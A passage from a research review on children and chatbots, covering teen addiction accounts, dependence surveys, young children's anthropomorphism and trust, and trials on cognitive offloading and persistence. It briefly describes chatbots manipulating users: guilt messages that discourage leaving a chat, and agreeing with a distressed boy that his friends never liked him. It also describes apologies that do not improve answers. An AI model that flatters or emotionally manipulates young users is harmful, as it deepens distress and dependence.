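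The evidence is stronger for some components of addiction than for others. The entries under salience most often describe feeling attached to a character, but someone can be attached to a character without thinking about it all day. Two thirds of the entries under withdrawal concern changes to the site. Some of those users were grieving for a deleted character, but others may just have disliked the new version. Tolerance strictly means that the same amount of chatting has less effect than before. One teenager began chatting daily as depression set in, but this could equally be because they needed more comfort. The evidence for conflict and relapse is more convincing, because these teenagers described wanting to stop and failing.

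Namvarpour and colleagues also looked at what led teenagers to cut down or stop. In 40 posts, the writer had realised that the app was doing harm. One quit after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romantic relationship. In another 36 posts, the writers asked for advice on quitting but had not necessarily quit. In 18 posts, teenagers gradually used the app less after they made friends, began a relationship or became busy with other things. In a further 17, they blamed stricter filters, which by one account blocked even hugs.

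The teenagers whose use faded once they had company fit the pattern of social compensation. They are also harder to describe as addicted, since someone with a lasting loss of control would be less likely to drift away from the app without much effort. New friends might not have been enough for those who kept returning whenever they felt low. The researchers used these accounts to argue for designs that make chatbots easier to leave.

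The study describes the problems some teenagers have with Character.AI, but it can't show how common those problems are. Searching for posts with the word "addict" mostly misses teenagers who use Character.AI contentedly, as well as those who are in difficulty but never post. The search words may also have affected the ranking of the components, since a search that includes "attach" and "quit" will find many posts about attachment and trying to quit. Each description was counted separately, so it isn't possible to tell from the counts whether any one teenager showed all six components.

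### Doubts about the label

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. As Dolan reports, they examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, and compared the studies' measurements with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. The studies showed that people form connections that matter to them, but did not establish either attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one study, 90% of student Replika users reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Those answers suggest that the students found the chatbot comforting, but don't show whether it served as a secure base or whether they had lost control of their use.

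The review has limits. The researchers had lost the detailed records of their first search and had to check their sources again, and they don't claim to have found every relevant study. They also covered technologies as different as care robots, scripted chatbots and apps that use large language models, although they were careful to separate them. They concluded that the 12 studies don't establish addiction, but some people may still be addicted. Given that conclusion, anyone who says chatbots are addictive needs better evidence than a report of strong feelings.

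The Drexel posts provide some of what those 12 studies lacked because they describe failed attempts to stop and missed classes. But they are teenagers' own accounts, and people can misjudge their own behaviour. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested this with 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. The researchers concluded that heavy use is more likely to be a habit for most people.

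Anderson and Wood suggest that news coverage contributes to the mistake. Over three years they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 adult users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Feeling less in control could make a habit harder to change. A teenager who reads many posts about being addicted to Character.AI might come to see their own nightly routine as an addiction.

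It is unclear how far this applies to teenagers who use companion chatbots. The first sample had an average age of 44, and 2% of 380 people is only about eight. A questionnaire can also miss people in real difficulty, so some people who feel addicted but score low may be right. The teenager who skipped classes to chat described a consequence for their schooling, which deserves attention even if "addicted" is the wrong word.

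### How common dependence is

Researchers have begun to measure dependence on chatbots with questionnaires. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes one that includes items on addictive behaviour, such as trying and failing to cut back. Such an item is more useful than a question about how much someone likes a chatbot because it measures loss of control. The study also measured attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection by other people. People bring this trait to their relationships and can have it without being attached to a chatbot.

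The share of chatbot users counted as dependent varies greatly with how researchers define dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. But MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions in which only 15% used one every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. The two surveys had different participants, so both results may be accurate. Still, "light to moderate dependence" probably includes many people whose daily lives are unaffected, since it covers three quarters of the users surveyed. Both surveys covered people who had already chosen to use the products, so neither provides an estimate for children in general.

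Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can make a rare problem look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 teenagers have lost control of their chatbot use, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 18 of them but also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, or 10%. The researchers would report a rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true 2%, and only about one in six of the flagged teenagers would have the problem. Follow-up interviews about sleep, schoolwork and attempts to stop would remove many of the errors.

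A better estimate for adolescents would require a random sample that includes those who rarely or never use chatbots, and would measure harm separately from how often teenagers use chatbots and how much they like them. Researchers would also need to follow up with the same teenagers several months later, as Xiao and colleagues did when they tracked addictive use of social media. A 13-year-old who spends every evening of the school holidays talking to a new chatbot character may have forgotten it by October. If she is still losing sleep over it the following spring, after several attempts to stop, there is a much stronger case for calling her use problematic.

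## How children of different ages understand a talking machine

People who worry about children and chatbots usually assume that children are more susceptible than adults. That could mean children are more likely to think a chatbot has a mind, to believe what it tells them, or to feel close to it. A child can be susceptible in one of these ways and not another. An eight-year-old may insist that ChatGPT is just a computer, but still believe everything it tells her about dolphins and miss its voice on a camping trip. A parent who explained to her that the machine has no feelings would be telling her something she already believes.

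### Seeing a mind in the machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human. Young children readily do this with devices that talk. In a variant of the false-belief test (the one in which someone moves a toy), adults understood that two AI devices, unlike two people, might share the same "beliefs". Children aged three to eight treated the devices like two people. By the age of five they expected each device to keep its own belief, so they were applying their newly learned understanding of minds to machines.

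*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 children aged five and six, only two of whom had used a chatbot before. The children made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, and a researcher checked each reply before the child heard it. Each child had one session with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both, each lasting up to ten minutes. An interviewer then asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do. The table gives the average number of yes answers to the five questions about each kind of ability.

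| Ability | Examples | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Seeing, hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling | Being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining | Pretending, joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing | Understanding, learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children didn't confuse Fluffo with a person, since they rated parents higher on every ability. But they said yes to most of the questions about Fluffo, including those about feelings. Some of these answers were reasonable. For example, Fluffo could in a sense hear, because a microphone picked up what the child said and Fluffo worked it into the story. The answers about happiness and sadness are better evidence of anthropomorphism. Young children also tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, which may have raised all the scores.

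The researchers suggest that Fluffo's moving face made it seem able to see, and that its stories and follow-up questions made it seem able to know and learn. They couldn't test this because they had no plainer chatbot to compare it with. If they are right, a company could make a chatbot seem more like a mind to a five-year-old just by animating its eyes.

The review *Honest machines?* found that children see less of a mind in machines as they grow older. Young children are highly susceptible to human-like design features, while older children and adults are less so. It is unclear whether this decline continues through adolescence. In their study of relational and transparent chatbots, Kim and colleagues detected no difference by age in how human-like 11- to 15-year-olds found the chatbots. The decline may be largely over by 11, or the study's two short transcripts may have been too little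 to reveal it. Kim and colleagues also cite work on Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which suggests that adolescents under 15 can still anthropomorphise chatbots strongly and sometimes describe them as friends similar to their human friends.

### Brain activity with and without a parent

During the storytelling sessions, the children wore caps that shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure oxygen-rich blood near the brain's surface, a rough sign of brain activity. The main result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people use to think about what someone else knows or intends. Up to 18 children provided usable data. Those who thought Fluffo was better at seeing and hearing had more activity in this region when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). There was no such link in the session with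 only a parent.

Kim, Chin and colleagues' explanation is that a child who believes Fluffo can see and hear works harder to guess what it is thinking, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining strange replies. That is plausible, but the session with both partners always came last. The children had already spent time with Fluffo by then, which could have reduced their activity even if the parent had sat in silence.

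The two correlations also support each other less than they seem to. The team measured each child's activity against that child's average across all three sessions, so a child who was above this average in one session had to be below it in at least one other. A positive correlation in one session therefore makes a negative one in another more likely. With 18 children, a correlation of 0.68 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

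Children with more activity in this region when alone with Fluffo also said they felt more scared. But the average and range of the answers imply that at most four of the 22 children who answered gave a rating above the lowest. The interviewer asked about mood only once, after the last session, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. The sample is large enough to show that many five- and six-year-olds think a chatbot has feelings and knowledge, but too small to show that chatbots frighten children or that a parent's presence calms them. Testing the effect of a parent would take more children, with the sessions in random order.

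### Whom children choose to ask

Children's trust in machines as sources of information seems to grow in the early school years. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults or classmates when they want facts about science or current events, or even predictions about the future.

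Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues tested whether children would rather ask a chatbot or their own parent for answers. They published the experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. At Uppsala University in Sweden, 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds each heard 21 questions. For each one, they chose whether to ask ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad, or their mother or father, who answered by phone from a nearby room. Only the chosen source replied, and neither was told when the child chose the other. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to suit its answers to the child's age and to ask no follow-up questions.

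There were seven questions of each kind, and scores ran from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). This range suggests that a score is the number of times a child chose ChatGPT minus the number of times the child chose the parent. The numbers in brackets are the averages converted on that assumption.

| Kind of question | Example | Six-year-olds: score (times ChatGPT chosen, out of 7) | Eight-year-olds: score (times ChatGPT chosen, out of 7) |
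|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away the moon is | +2.23 (4.6) | +2.09 (4.5) |
| Other people | What it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing | +2.74 (4.9) | +2.83 (4.9) |
| The child's own life | The child's first word | −2.60 (2.2) | −4.26 (1.4) |

The researchers had expected children to prefer ChatGPT for questions about facts and their parent for questions about their own lives, but had made no prediction for questions about other people. The children's preference for ChatGPT was slightly stronger for questions about other people than for factual ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On average, they still took about two of the seven questions about other people to their parent.

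Of the children, 82% said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds, which implies about 70% of the six-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old thought the parent knew more than the AI, while the six-year-olds were evenly split on who knew most. Astor and colleagues call this combination a "developmental paradox", but the two beliefs are compatible, since adults know that encyclopaedias contain errors and still consult them before asking a relative. The children's choices changed less with age than their opinions did, as the scores for facts and for other people were nearly the same at six and eight. The clearest change was that eight-year-olds turned to their parents even more for questions about themselves. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

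The authors acknowledge several limits. They used one AI system and a fairly uniform sample from one university city, and they tested the two age groups at different times. The children had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand, with no equivalent warm-up for the parent, and the novelty of the voice may have attracted them. Nobody asked the children to explain their choices. A boy might ask a machine about a classmate's stare because he trusts its judgement, or because he would be embarrassed to ask his mother. The study also had no adult group, and adults given the same choice might well have asked ChatGPT the question about the moon too.

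Choosing to ask a source is also different from believing it. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, let 30 children aged five and six learn about obscure animals from either an Amazon Echo smart speaker or a person. The children asked the speaker more often, but they didn't trust it more than the person. The Uppsala children may have made the same distinction, but their choices alone can't show whether they did. Children's preferences also depend on the topic. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research project at the University of Michigan, children preferred to ask people about their own health. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but can't experience or empathise.

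### Trust after a mistake

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 American children aged four to seven and 168 adults play the same guessing game with either a person or a small humanoid robot, shown in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three invented names for an unfamiliar object, and the player then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, it either admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or said it had answered wrongly on purpose.

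Both children and adults tended to trust the robot at first. In the first round, before they had any evidence of its ability, 62% of the children and 80% of the adults who played with it chose the name it suggested, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Once a partner began making mistakes, the rate at which six- and seven-year-olds followed its suggestions fell by an average of 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for adults. Four- and five-year-olds didn't differ clearly from either group. Children became more distrustful when the partner had misled them on purpose, whereas adults reacted much the same to all three kinds of error.

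The children trusted the robot more if they thought it knew a lot of answers, but not if they thought it could think or tell good from bad. Adults saw the robot as less human-like than children did but kept following its bad advice for longer, so people can trust a machine too much even when they regard it as mindless.

The six- and seven-year-olds were more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologised than a person who gave the same apology. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children hear a person's apology as good manners, but take a robot's as sincere because they don't expect a robot to apologise. This could matter with chatbots, which often apologise when a user corrects them, even though the apology doesn't make the next answer more likely to be right.

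The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers hadn't originally planned it, and the adults played alone online, while each child had a parent and an experimenter present. There was no penalty for a wrong guess, so some adults may have accepted the suggestions without much thought. A ten-minute game about invented words is also very different from months of conversation with a chatbot. But *Honest machines?* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which older children and adults tend to over-trust machines as informants more than younger children do.

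Among adolescents, differences by age seem small. In the study of relational and transparent chatbots, older participants trusted the relational one slightly less, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust.

Children may be less cautious than adults about what a device does with information. Girouard and Gelman taught 4- to 17-year-olds and adults how location trackers work, then asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Children under about 11 thought almost entirely of finding lost things, while adults consistently objected, often on grounds of privacy or safety. Younger children also tended to hold users responsible for what happened to information they put online. The tracker findings may not apply to chatbots, but a seven-year-old could doubt a chatbot's answers without wondering who might read the secrets she tells it.

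### Feeling close to it

There is less evidence on how close children feel to chatbots. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland held a workshop on AI in the summer of 2025 and reported that many of the children described AI as a friend and said they felt attached to it. These findings are preliminary, and children may call anyone a "friend", from a confidant to someone they met that day, so their answers don't show how many would seek out a chatbot when upset or miss it if it disappeared.

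Children in the storytelling study could enjoy Fluffo's company without seeing much of a mind in it. Of the 19 who named a favourite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven the one with both Fluffo and their parent, and four the one with the parent alone. How much of a mind they saw in Fluffo didn't predict their choice, though with so few children the study could only have detected a strong link. When the interviewer asked whom they would like to tell stories with next time, half of the 20 who answered wanted both Fluffo and their parent.

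But how close children feel to a machine is related to what they believe about its mind. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a social robot told children that it lacked human psychological capacities. This made the robot seem less human-like, and children trusted it less and felt less close to it. Such reminders may therefore work on some children, including young ones, but they would have less effect on a child who already knows that the character has no feelings and likes it anyway.

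### What a comparison with adults would need

None of these studies compares children and adults on how close they come to feel to the same chatbot, or how readily they form a habit of using it. The study of relational and transparent chatbots comes nearest, because adolescents and their parents read the same transcripts. Parents were less keen on the relational style than adolescents were, but the paper describes the parents' task both as choosing for their child and as choosing for themselves. If they were choosing for their child, their preference reflects what they thought suitable rather than how strongly the style affected them. The parents also rated both chatbots for human-likeness, trust and closeness, but the published analysis covers only the adolescents' ratings. Analysing the parents' ratings would be an easy first step towards comparing the two groups.

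Such a comparison should measure how much a design feature changes each group's reactions. It isn't enough to ask which group gives higher ratings. For a warm and a plain version of the same chatbot, the calculation would be:

extra effect on children = (children's rating of warm − children's rating of plain) − (adults' rating of warm − adults' rating of plain)

Suppose that on a five-point scale of closeness, children rate the plain version 3.0 and the warm one 3.5, while adults rate them 1.5 and 2.5. Children feel closer to both versions, but the warm style raises their rating by 0.5 and the adults' by 1.0. The extra effect on children is therefore 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, meaning the warm style influenced adults more. This calculation assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026), in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, tested a trust questionnaire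 with children and concluded that scales made for adults have limitations with younger users. Researchers could avoid some of these limitations by recording behavior, such as whether people follow a bad suggestion or come back the next day without a prompt.

*Honest machines?* calls for research that directly compares how design features affect different age groups. Without it, nobody can assume that a feature affects children at least as much as it affects adults. A message that makes an adult feel guilty about leaving a chat might affect a nine-year-old more, or she might ignore it because her friend is at the door. Even if children are no more susceptible, they may still need more protection, because a six-year-old finds it harder than her mother does to stop something she enjoys and has no say in which apps are on the family tablet.

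## Effects on attention and thinking

Teachers who complain that pupils can't concentrate any more may be describing several different problems. A pupil may drift off halfway down a page, turn to something more tempting, forget what she has read, or stop at the first hard question. Psychologists measure the abilities behind these problems separately, and a chatbot could affect one without affecting the others.

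| Ability | What it means | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | Staying on a dull task | The d2 test, in which a child crosses out every "d" with two dashes on a sheet of similar figures, or a parent's ratings on a checklist |
| Self-control | Holding back an impulse or waiting for a larger reward | Choices such as $10 tomorrow or $20 in eight days, or questionnaires about inhibition and planning |
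| Memory | Holding something in mind for a few seconds, or keeping what one has learned | Repeating digits backwards, or a test some time after the lesson |
| Persistence | Carrying on when a task gets hard | How often people skip a problem when they are free to do so |

### Attention in children who use chatbots

No study published by late 2026 appears to have tested children's sustained attention before and after months of chatbot use. SRCD's *Emerging Policy Considerations for AI’s Impact on Children’s Wellbeing* (2026), a brief from a society of child development researchers, says that the evidence on children still lags behind the products.

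The existing research is mostly surveys. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), cites one study, by Coyne and colleagues, in which American children who used AI more also had more attention problems and were more aggressive and emotionally reactive. The study measured the children only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the problems came first.

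Children who already struggle to concentrate may have more use for a chatbot. For *Adolescents’ use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork*, Klarin, Hoff and colleagues (2024) surveyed 385 Swedish adolescents with an average age of 14 and 359 with an average age of 17. In both groups, those who had more trouble with planning, inhibition and flexible thinking found chatbots more useful for schoolwork, especially for completing assignments.

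Very few studies have directly tested how chatbots affect children's attention and thinking. The systematic review *AI Chatbots and Cognitive Control* includes one study that tested the working memory of three pupils, aged 11 to 13, before and after they used a chatbot for schoolwork. The pupils took the N-back test, in which a person says whether each item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier.

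*Brain scans suggest first graders don't engage their control networks like adults* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a small imaging study of people brainstorming with a chatbot. Six-year-olds showed less communication than adults within and between the brain networks for self-regulation and focused attention. Those networks are still maturing at six, so the difference isn't evidence that chatbots weaken them. It somewhat supports the researchers' advice that an adult should guide young children's chatbot use.

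Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argumentative essay with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a questionnaire about mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. But the students rated their own work on only that essay. Someone who lets a program do part of the writing will naturally attend less to it, and may still concentrate normally on later tasks.

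### Why a chatbot need not act like a feed

The closest long-term evidence is about social media. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) describes a study by Nivins and colleagues that followed 8,324 American children for four years from the age of nine or ten. The children reported how long they spent on social media, television or videos, and video games, and their parents rated their attention and hyperactivity. Children who spent a lot of time on social media gradually became more inattentive. Nivins and colleagues found no such link for television or games, and no increase in hyperactivity.

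Contemporary Pediatrics' *Social media use linked to rising inattentive ADHD symptoms in children* (2026) describes the link as causal. That claim is too strong because the researchers did not assign children to use social media. They did account for family background and genetic risk of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They also found that children who were already inattentive did not later use social media more, which is evidence against inattention causing heavier use.

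A later analysis of the same national cohort makes the direction of the effect less clear. According to Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD*, a rise in problematic use among 11,286 adolescents was followed by more ADHD symptoms a year later, between the ages of 14 and 16. But between 14 and 15, symptoms also preceded problematic use. The link from problematic use to later symptoms appeared only when parents rated the symptoms, not when the adolescents did. Parents who are frustrated by their child's phone use may be quicker to rate the child as inattentive.

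The Karolinska researchers describe the effect as small for any one child, and scores on standard tests of attention have barely changed over the years. In Education Next's *Pay Attention, Kid!*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham describes an analysis of 179 research reports that found no change in children's average performance on the d2 test between 1990 and 2021. Another analysis, of more than 135,000 people, found that working memory had declined slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for digits and 0.17 for positions on a screen. With a gap of 0.17, the average person in the weaker group still does better than about 43% of the stronger group. All these data predate ChatGPT. They make it less likely that teachers are seeing a large loss of the capacity to pay attention, and Willingham suspects that pupils can still concentrate but more readily choose not to.

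Torkel Klingberg, one of the Karolinska researchers, suggests that social media distracts children through messages and notifications, and that even wondering whether a message has arrived can break their concentration. An assistant such as ChatGPT causes little distraction of this kind. Reading its answers and deciding what to ask next is more like looking something up than scrolling. The results for television and games also suggest that screen time doesn't in itself harm attention.

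Some chatbots come closer to Klingberg's description. A companion app that sends dozens of notifications a day could interrupt a child as often as a group chat does, and a voice chatbot requires no reading. An assistant might also make homework feel duller. Willingham describes an experiment in which people sat alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, either in a nearly bare room or in one with a laptop, Lego and puzzles they were not allowed to touch. The second group was more bored. A pupil with a chatbot open beside her worksheet may be tempted to have it do the work for her, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the work harder to bear.

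### Handing over the work

Researchers know more about cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work. People did this with shopping lists and calculators long before chatbots, and it usually improves their results while they have the tool. Whether it does harm depends on why the person is doing the task. A 16-year-old who uses a calculator in a physics lesson loses little because she can already divide, but a nine-year-old who uses one for division exercises gets the right answers without the practice the exercises were meant to provide.

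Chatbots widen the range of tasks that a pupil can hand over, from dividing fractions to planning an essay. They also make it easy to mistake reading for learning, because a worked solution looks obvious once it is on the screen. Following it doesn't give the pupil practice in finding the first step without help, which is the skill that an exam tests.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) provides the main evidence from a school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, from about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school, took part in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The trial's four 90-minute maths sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT,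 and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints. All three groups then took a test without any help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with textbook group | Test score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

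The 17% is a relative figure. If the textbook group had averaged 60 points out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". Pupils could ask it for the answer, so they hadn't worked out many of the problems they got right.

GPT Tutor did less damage, probably because a pupil who gets a hint still has to take the next step. But it also drew on input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work. The trial therefore can't show how much the hints and the teachers' input each contributed. GPT-4 was also much less reliable at maths than current models, so some of the GPT Base pupils may have learned its mistakes. A more accurate model would remove that problem but make copying even more tempting.

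Pupils who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the textbook group but learned no more. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have concluded that both were very successful.

### Newer evidence from students' work

The Turkish trial lasted only a few sessions, while pupils can now use chatbots for homework all year. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their offloading, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts its problems to the student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems a chatbot can easily do, and they later did worse on such material in supervised tests.

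FutureEd, an education policy centre, describes what is probably the same analysis, a June 2026 working paper called *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Rismanchian, one of the paper's researchers, worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science. This is stronger evidence than a survey in which pupils say how much they rely on AI, because the tests were supervised. But nobody randomly assigned ChatGPT to these students, and the pandemic and other changes also occurred during those ten years. The researchers also had to infer from the students' speed that they were using a chatbot.

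The Turkish team has since run a larger school trial in which teachers, rather than pupils, used AI. FutureEd reports that the trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school pupils in spring 2025. Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks the teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the quality suffered. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when pupils offload their thinking to AI, though it suggests that adults are tempted to do the same.

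### Giving up sooner

A pupil who has relied on a chatbot may also try less hard without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The other two experiments were similar, and the last used reading comprehension.

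| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude those who couldn't do fractions. But weak participants with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

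In all three experiments, people solved fewer problems after losing the AI. The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment, which was the largest of the three and the better designed of the two on fractions. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by also removing a sidebar from the control group. But that sidebar held only solutions those people had already seen, so it would be easier to give up than GPT-5.

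How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who ignored it solved 89%, more than the control group did. An AI they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

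The participants were adults doing short exercises for money, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. A 12-year-old still learning fractions has more to lose from missed practice, but a teacher may notice that she is missing it. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses, so the effect may persist.

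### The essay-writing study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, received far more attention than any of these experiments. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity across networks for memory, attention and executive control, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

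Weaker connectivity is to be expected while a program does the writing, and it doesn't show that the brain has changed, despite headlines about brain damage. Lingering effects would be more worrying, but only 18 people came back for the session that tested them, and they were split between two conditions. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. The finding about recall is the most believable, since people remember less of what they didn't compose, and it doesn't depend on the brain recordings. None of the participants was a child.

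### When the chatbot asks the questions

Offloading depends on the child asking and the machine answering. Ying Xu, an education researcher, and her colleagues have studied what happens when the machine asks the questions. In an experiment published in *Child Development* in 2022, 117 children aged three to six listened to a story read by either an adult or a conversational agent. In half the cases, the reader also stopped to ask questions about the story and respond to what the child said. The questions improved the children's understanding of the story, and the agent's questions worked about as well as the adult's. Children who were asked questions also talked more about the story and less about other things.

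This is good evidence that talking with a machine can help young children learn, at least for one story at a time. People had planned the agent's questions to fit the story, and the children could not get the agent to do their thinking for them. An AI toy may also ask a five-year-old questions as they chat freely, but those questions may be meant to keep him talking and may have nothing to do with the story. A child who would otherwise have listened alone could gain a good deal from the agent, but it would add little for a child whose father would have read to her and talked about the pictures.

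Tutoring software for schools generally improves learning, but the size of the benefit depends on what researchers compare it with, according to *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading in children*, a 2026 trial of reading training for children with ADHD.

### Where habit comes in

A pupil who opens a chatbot out of habit whenever he gets stuck may copy the answer and miss the practice. The next problem is then harder than it would have been, which gives him another reason to open the chatbot.

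Experiments have tested only the last part of this chain. Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues controlled who had a chatbot, and the people who could get answers from it did worse after it was taken away. Neither team measured whether using it had become automatic, and their experiments were too short for that to be likely, since the typical habit in the study by Lally and colleagues took about two months of daily repetition to form. The harm therefore doesn't require a habit. A pupil who deliberately copies an answer misses the same practice as one who copies it without thinking, but a habit would make him miss it far more often.

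Liu and colleagues suggest two ways offloading might lead to more offloading. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and more tiring than it used to, so they hand over more. People who seldom work alone also never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither.

*Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* found that students who depended more on AI were worse at keeping up their effort when work became difficult. It can't show whether they lost that ability through using AI or turned to AI because they lacked it. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a qualitative study of adolescents, defines AI dependency partly by difficulty moderating use and by interference with school or social life. Because it starts from such cases, it can describe how dependent teenagers see their situation,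 but it can't show how many pupils who offload thinking to AI become dependent.

In *“Screen Time” to “AI Time”*, Nagata and Tsuchiya (2026) propose that researchers study time with AI as a separate influence on children. But time alone doesn't show how a child uses AI. A girl who spends an hour asking for hints may learn a lot of algebra, while a boy can copy ten answers in five minutes and, measured only by time, seem the more careful user.

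## Effects on emotional wellbeing

Young people who confide in chatbots tend to be more distressed than those who don't, and there are three possible explanations. Distressed children may seek out chatbots, as when a boy who has quarrelled with his friends can't sleep and opens a chatbot because everyone he knows is in bed. Chatbots may also worsen distress, perhaps by agreeing with him that his friends never liked him. Or something else may cause both the distress and the chatbot use. A boy whose family has just moved to a new town may be miserable and have long evenings to fill with a chatbot, and he would be just as miserable without it. All three explanations can apply to the same child.

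How well a study can separate them depends mostly on its design.

| Design | Could the distress have come first? | Could a third factor have caused both? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at one moment | Yes | Yes, unless the researchers measured it and allowed for it |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Less likely, if distress rises after the chatbot use | Yes, unless the researchers measured it and allowed for it |
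| Experiment that randomly assigns chatbots | No, apart from chance differences | No, apart from chance differences |

Most of the evidence on children comes from surveys at one moment, while nearly all the experiments involved adults.

### The Ontario survey

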